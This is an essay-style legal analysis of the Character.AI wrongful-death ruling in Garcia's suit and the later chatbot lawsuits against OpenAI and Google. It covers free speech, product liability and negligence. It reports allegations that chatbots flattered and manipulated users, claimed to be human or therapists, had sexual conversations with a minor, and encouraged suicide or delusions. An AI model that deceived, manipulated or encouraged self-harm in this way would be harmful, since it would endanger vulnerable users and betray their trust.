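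Salib offers a better answer to the warnings about censorship. Under his theory, the government would still need a genuine reason to restrict what people read, so a ban on criticising the president would presumably fail. But in *Kleindienst*, his leading case, the Supreme Court upheld a law that excluded people for advocating communism. A test that allows such a law might not stop a government from censoring people in the name of security. FIRE's warning is therefore persuasive against broad laws, even if protection for chatbots would also make some suits like Garcia's harder to win.

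CDT and EFF took no position on who should win, but wrote that chatbots could still give rise to liability even if their output were recognised as speech.

Branum (2026), in *If AI Outputs Aren't Speech, Who Has to Prove They're Human?*, raised a practical objection. In a hypothetical example, a state requires labels on AI-generated election messages but exempts messages that a person wrote or adopted. A campaign volunteer tells an AI agent to promote a candidate, and weeks later it is still writing and posting messages the volunteer has never seen. Officials would have to decide whether the volunteer had adopted them. AI-writing detectors are unreliable, and proof that a real person controls an account doesn't show who wrote the text. Branum, who works at CDT, fears that platforms would demand proof of identity instead, which would make it harder to speak anonymously.

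This is a good argument against a general rule that only human-made text is protected. It has little bearing on Garcia's suit, because everyone knew that the company's software had produced the replies. Branum accepts that courts can often handle the question in an individual case, where they can examine the prompts and the product's design.

### The refused appeal

Character Technologies and Google each asked Judge Conway to allow an interlocutory appeal, which takes place before the case ends, and to pause the case in the meantime. In an unrelated case, the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware said that such an appeal must involve a controlling question of law on which there is substantial ground for disagreement, and that an answer must bring the end of the litigation materially closer. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, in a bankruptcy case, took a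 controlling question to mean one of "pure" law, which judges can decide without studying the record. Even if the trial judge allows the appeal, the appeals court can decline to hear it.

FIRE argued that whether LLM output is speech is such a question, and that waiting was risky because early rulings on new technology tend to last. It cited *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), an early interpretation of the law that shields websites from liability for what users post, which hundreds of courts later followed. But *Zeran* gained that influence after an appeals court ruled, so it is a better argument for getting an appellate decision than for fearing a district judge's order.

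Two technology trade groups, NetChoice and Chamber of Progress (2025), filed a brief supporting Google's request. On its web page about the case, NetChoice warned of uncertainty for the industry but wrongly said Judge Conway had ruled that AI output is unprotected. Garcia's side replied that the speech questions might be "controversial, important, or potentially influential for courts" but would do little to move the case forward, according to Mealey's *Family* (2025).

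In early July, Judge Conway rejected four proposed amicus briefs as unhelpful to her decision, according to Mealey's *Judge Won't Consider Amicus Briefs In Deciding AI Speech Appeal Certification* (2025). The rejected briefs appear to have included FIRE's and the one from CDT and EFF.

She refused the appeal itself on July 15, and MLex reported two reasons, which match two parts of the test. The first was that the case would continue even after a reversal, so an appeal would not bring its end much closer. CDT and EFF had inadvertently supported this reason by conceding that protected output could still lead to liability. The second was that the appeals judges would have to analyse Garcia's factual allegations, so the question was not one of pure law.

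Her point about the factual allegations is harder to reconcile with her original order, where she asked the general question of why an LLM's words are speech at all. But if the answer depends on how Character.AI in particular works, as her use of Barrett's concurrence suggests, an appeal in July 2025 would have been premature.

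## The product-liability ruling and later lawsuits against chatbot makers

Judge Conway left the speech question open but decided whether Character.AI is a product. Garcia needed the app to count as one because Florida makes companies liable without proof of carelessness only for defective products. Character Technologies argued that its app was a service. The slide deck *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) quotes the company's motion, in which it likened the suit to failed ones over music, films, television and video games, and argued that product liability does not cover "intangible content and ideas."

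Conway ruled that the app is a product so far as Garcia's claims arise from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app."

### What counts as a product

Florida law does not define "product." The Florida Supreme Court follows a section of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American injury law, that gives only examples, such as a car, a water heater and a chair. A later edition defines a product as tangible property distributed commercially. It adds that other things, such as electricity, can qualify if they are distributed and used in a similar enough way.

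Florida's highest court considers the purpose of strict liability and what courts elsewhere have done before it extends the doctrine to a new situation. It has extended the doctrine to injured bystanders and to companies that lease out defective goods. Judge Conway described this method, but she surveyed other courts' decisions without asking whether applying strict liability to an app would serve the doctrine's purpose.

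Those courts generally refuse to treat ideas, images and words as products. In *Wilson v. Midway Games* (2002), a mother claimed that a video game had inspired a player to stab her son. In *James v. Meow Media* (2002), the plaintiffs blamed games, a film and internet material for a killer's acts. Both product claims failed. The judges in *James* distinguished the "tangible containers" of ideas from what the ideas communicate. On that view, poisonous ink makes a book a defective product, but a dangerous idea does not.

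An app has no physical form, and courts disagree about which parts of it, if any, are products. In *Jacobs v. Meta* (2023), a California state court thought Facebook was more like a service because it connects users, though the court did not consider whether features such as recommendation algorithms might be products. Later that year, a federal court in California let some product claims over teenagers' social media addiction proceed against Meta, Google and other companies, in its *Order granting and denying in part* their motions. Judge Conway summarised that ruling as finding that the alleged defects in the platforms' functions resembled defects in tangible goods more than they resembled ideas or free expression.

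Conway took the second approach and relied mainly on a Florida trial court's ruling in *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022). A driver for the ride-hailing company Lyft had hit the plaintiff, who claimed that a defective app had distracted the driver. The court reasoned that the medium that delivers information is "clearly a product", even if the information is not, and that the claim arose from the app's defect, not from any idea in it.

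*Brookes* is weak support for Garcia. It binds no other court, and the meaning of the words on the screen had nothing to do with the crash, since an app can distract a driver whatever its messages say. Setzer, however, was allegedly harmed by what he read.

*T.V. v. Grindr* (2024), which Conway also cited, is closer. The plaintiff complained that the dating app Grindr had no age-detection tools and showed users the people nearest to them first. The magistrate judge accepted that these complaints concerned the app's design, not its users' messages. But the magistrate judge's opinion was only a recommendation. Grindr objected to it, and the parties ended the case before a district judge adopted it, as Conway acknowledged in a footnote.

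### Sorting the allegations

Garcia's complaint mixed objections to the app's design with objections to what the Characters wrote. Judge Conway gave examples of each.

| Allegation | Conway's group | Does it depend on what a message says? |
|---|---|---|
| The app did not confirm users' ages | Design | No |
| The app had no reporting mechanism | Design | No |
| Users could not exclude indecent content | Design | Partly, since a filter has to judge messages |
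| The company programmed Characters to use human mannerisms | Design | Partly |
| Characters had sexual conversations with Setzer | Content | Yes |
| Characters made remarks about suicide | Content | Yes |

Human mannerisms are the hardest to classify as design or expression because Garcia used the term for several things. The ellipsis that appeared while a Character supposedly typed is part of the interface and conveys no idea, so it is easy to classify as design. A stutter or an "Uhm" is part of the text of a reply. A novelist who gives a character a stutter is making an expressive choice, and the Supreme Court counted characters and dialogue among the features that make video games speech. A Character's insistence that it is a real person is even closer to expression because it is a statement that can be true or false.

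One could defend Judge Conway's distinction between design defects and content by asking whether Garcia could describe the defect without quoting a particular message. She could object that the company built every Character to sound human, regardless of what any one Character wrote. But a lawyer can rephrase almost any complaint about content as a complaint about design, for example by changing "the Character encouraged him" to "the company designed Characters that encourage users".

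The mannerisms also add to the tension that FIRE noticed in Garcia's complaint. The more deliberately the company made its Characters stutter, the stronger her claim about design becomes, but this also strengthens the evidence of human expression in the output.

Judge Conway did not make Garcia separate harm caused by the design from harm caused by the words. She reasoned that even if the conversations ultimately harmed Setzer, they "were only possible because of the alleged design defects." Her exception for "ideas or expressions" protects very little if a company is liable for harmful messages whenever a design flaw made them possible.

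Garcia would also have had to prove that link. For example, the app lacked an age check, but Setzer was 14 and the app was rated for ages twelve and over, so an accurate check would have let him in. It would have protected him only if the company had also set a higher minimum age or given teenagers a different version. After the January 2026 settlements, AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* listed causation among the open questions, since many factors influence suicides.

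### Can design and content be separated?

Goldman thinks courts should hold that intangible things are never products, and he called the distinction between an app's design and its content "completely nonsensical". He had already objected to that distinction in the social media cases. He thinks a company's design choices are part of its expression, so the First Amendment should protect them too. He also thinks nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does, which is to deliver content.

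Goldman's argument is persuasive when applied to Garcia's deceptive-practices claim. Conway let that claim proceed partly because the company had promoted Characters that insisted they were real people and others that posed as therapists. Goldman considered the insistence on being real editorial content, not marketing, and thought the therapist role sounded like gameplay. Elsewhere in the order, Conway treated the Characters' same human likeness as a matter of design.

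His argument is weaker against the age checks and the reporting tool. A jury would have to hear what children might see on the app to decide whether it needed them, but the company could add both without changing what Characters write to adults. That is the best reason for drawing the line where the federal social media ruling did. The line can also protect speakers, since the court in *James* used it to reject a claim over violent media.

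Goldman also wrote that the First Amendment forbids the government to require age checks online, and that an app without them therefore cannot be "defective". The Supreme Court weakened this argument in June 2025, when it upheld a Texas age-check law in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*. But that law covers only websites with a large share of sexual material harmful to minors, so the decision does not settle whether a court could require a general chatbot app to check ages.

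He also questioned the failure-to-warn claim. Setzer used the app and his mother, Garcia, did not, so it is unclear whether she would have seen a warning. Under Florida law, a plaintiff who did not read a label generally cannot blame her injury on what it left out. The defendants wanted Garcia to allege that she monitored her son's technology or usually read warnings, but Judge Conway knew of no authority that required this.

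### The duty of care

Garcia's negligence claim required her to show that the defendants owed a duty of care, whether or not the app was a product. Judge Conway found that duty under *McCain v. Florida Power* (1992), which requires a defendant whose conduct creates a "zone of risk" to reduce the danger or make sure that sufficient precautions protect others from it. The danger need only be foreseeable in general terms, so Garcia did not have to show that anyone could have predicted her son's death. A later Florida case adds that the defendant must be able to control the risk.

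Conway thought releasing the app met both conditions. The complaint was "replete" with allegations that the defendants knew of the dangers, including that Google employees had warned about LaMDA. The defendants' control over the app had not been enough to create a special duty to prevent Setzer's suicide, but it was enough here because *McCain* concerns control over the danger rather than the person.

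This duty is broad because Conway did not limit it to children or to companion apps. She also applied the exception for "ideas or expressions" only to the product claims, so other plaintiffs could sue for negligence over a chatbot's words directly, if free speech law lets them. But duty is only the first element of negligence, and Garcia would still have had to prove that the defendants were careless and that their carelessness caused the death.

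### Two routes to Google

Google did not run the app, so Garcia offered two other grounds for holding it liable, and Judge Conway accepted both. A Google spokesperson told Law360, in *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, that the company strongly disagreed and had not designed the app "or any component part of it."

The first route treats Google as the maker of a component. Such a company is liable if its part was defective and caused the harm, or if it substantially helped build the part into the finished product and this made the product defective. Conway wrote that Garcia's claim would have failed if she had alleged only that Character Technologies used technology like LaMDA that Google had made public. But Garcia also alleged that Google contributed intellectual property and AI technology, and that the app could not have existed without Google's computing power.

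Conway contrasted Google's alleged role with the lesser role of a company that had designed car seats together with the carmaker Saturn. The court in that case found that the joint design work was not substantial participation, since most components have to fit into something.

Google's component was allegedly defective because the model seemed human, which led Setzer to read too much meaning into its text. Age checks and reporting tools belong to the app, not the underlying model, so this part of the ruling rests on the allegation that is hardest to classify as a matter of design.

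Goldman, who said he was no expert in product liability, feared that any company supplying an LLM could become strictly liable for whatever other firms built with it. Suppliers might then stop letting outsiders build on their models, which would concentrate the industry further. The car-seat comparison partly addresses this concern, since it suggests that merely selling access to a model is not substantial participation. But a supplier can be liable without participating if its model is itself defective, and Conway did not explain in her order when a general-purpose model is defective.

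The second route to holding Google liable was aiding and abetting, which required that Google knew Character Technologies was distributing a defective product and gave it substantial help. Google argued that this theory cannot apply to strict liability, where even the manufacturer need not know of the defect. Conway replied in a footnote that a plaintiff can still prove that the helper knew.

The law requires actual knowledge, so suspicion or ignoring "red flags" is not enough. Conway relied on *Perlman v. Wells Fargo*, in which a bank's investigator had quickly noticed unusual activity in the accounts of a man running a Ponzi scheme. She thought Google's internal reports on LaMDA's dangers could likewise support an inference of knowledge. But the bank's investigator had examined the fraudster's own accounts, whereas Google's staff had raised concerns about LaMDA before Character.AI existed.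 Garcia's allegation that the app's model was first built at Google makes the two cases somewhat more alike. Goldman pointed out that either company might have fixed the problems since then, and that Google could offer evidence of this later.

In considering whether Google had substantially helped Character Technologies, Conway addressed *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), in which victims of an ISIS attack accused social media companies of aiding the group. The Supreme Court rejected that claim, partly because ISIS had used the platforms "just like everyone else". Conway found Garcia's case different because Google had allegedly supplied services available only to highly sophisticated customers and tailored them to Character Technologies' needs. She also noted Garcia's allegations about how long Google had helped and the close relationship between the companies.

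The distinction from *Taamneh* is sound if Google did tailor its services to Character Technologies. But those services were cloud computing and specialised chips, which Google also supplies to other businesses. Evidence that Character Technologies got the same service as other large customers would have made the case look more like *Taamneh*.

### The lawsuits that followed

Most of the later suits are against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Searches on December 6, 2026 found no court decision that follows, distinguishes or rejects Judge Conway's order, but they did not cover rulings after April 2026 in *Lyons v. OpenAI*, a federal case in California. It is also unclear whether the parties have cited the order in *Raine v. OpenAI*, the Florida State University case or Florida's own suit, all described below.

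Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, describes the order as confirming that courts are extending their reasoning from social media cases to AI systems, but one trial judge's ruling is weak evidence of a trend.

In August 2025 the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that ChatGPT had validated his suicidal thoughts before he took his own life. Their claims include strict liability, negligence and failure to warn. In February 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), a California court coordinated twelve such cases, so one judge handles them together before trial. The coordination order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), lists *Raine* among them. Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* describes the suits as arising from GPT-4o, an earlier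 OpenAI model.

By December 2026, Judge Ethan Schulman was overseeing 33 coordinated suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, as Character Technologies argued about its app. The families reply that ChatGPT is defective because OpenAI chose to put emotional intimacy ahead of safety. Judge Schulman does not have to follow a federal judge's reading of Florida law.

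One of the newer suits shows how hard the allegations can be to sort. Charbel Habib's 15-year-old son, Mathias, died in April 2026. Habib said in KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" appeared 32 times in three of the boy's sessions with ChatGPT. The San Francisco Focal reports that the family also accuses ChatGPT of romanticising the deaths of ancient philosophers and of failing to end the conversation when Mathias expressed suicidal thoughts. The first two complaints concern ideas, while the last concerns a missing safeguard, though that safeguard would have to react to what Mathias wrote.

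Plaintiffs can plead other claims in case product liability fails. In *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation*, a complaint filed in San Francisco in April 2026, the plaintiff pleaded strict liability, negligence, and negligent entrustment, which means carelessly giving something dangerous to a person likely to misuse it. If a court decides that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product, the ordinary negligence claim could still proceed.

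A widow whose husband died in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University has sued OpenAI in federal court in Florida, alleging that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. In September 2026 OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In October the widow answered that the First Amendment does not shield OpenAI's conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). Neither report mentions a ruling on the motion.

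Judge Conway's ruling is a natural one to cite in this case. If Florida law applies, the widow could argue from *McCain* that OpenAI needed to foresee only a general danger, not one man's plan. But Setzer harmed himself, while this case involves a crime by a third person. Conway did not consider when a chatbot maker must protect strangers from its users.

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026, alleging deceptive practices and harm to Floridians. Eight more states filed suits on October 14. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reported that all nine states' cases were then pending in state courts.

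In the October suits, the eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of falsely telling the public that its products were safe. They also cite ChatGPT's flattery and its imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company manipulated users and made them dependent. These claims resemble Garcia's objection to the chatbot's human mannerisms, but a state that sues over a company's own safety promises does not have to prove that the chatbot is a product or that its output is not speech.

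*Lyons v. OpenAI* concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly fed his delusions. His estate sued in federal court in San Francisco in December 2025, and his mother's estate sued separately in state court. OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause the federal case because of the state one. Seeborg refused on April 13, 2026, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. His ruling concerned the overlap between the cases, not product liability or free speech.

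Google now also faces a suit over its own chatbot, Gemini. The family of a man named Gavalas, who began using Gemini in August 2025, has filed what appears to be the first wrongful-death suit over it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide*. Because Google makes Gemini itself, the family does not need either of the indirect theories that Garcia used.
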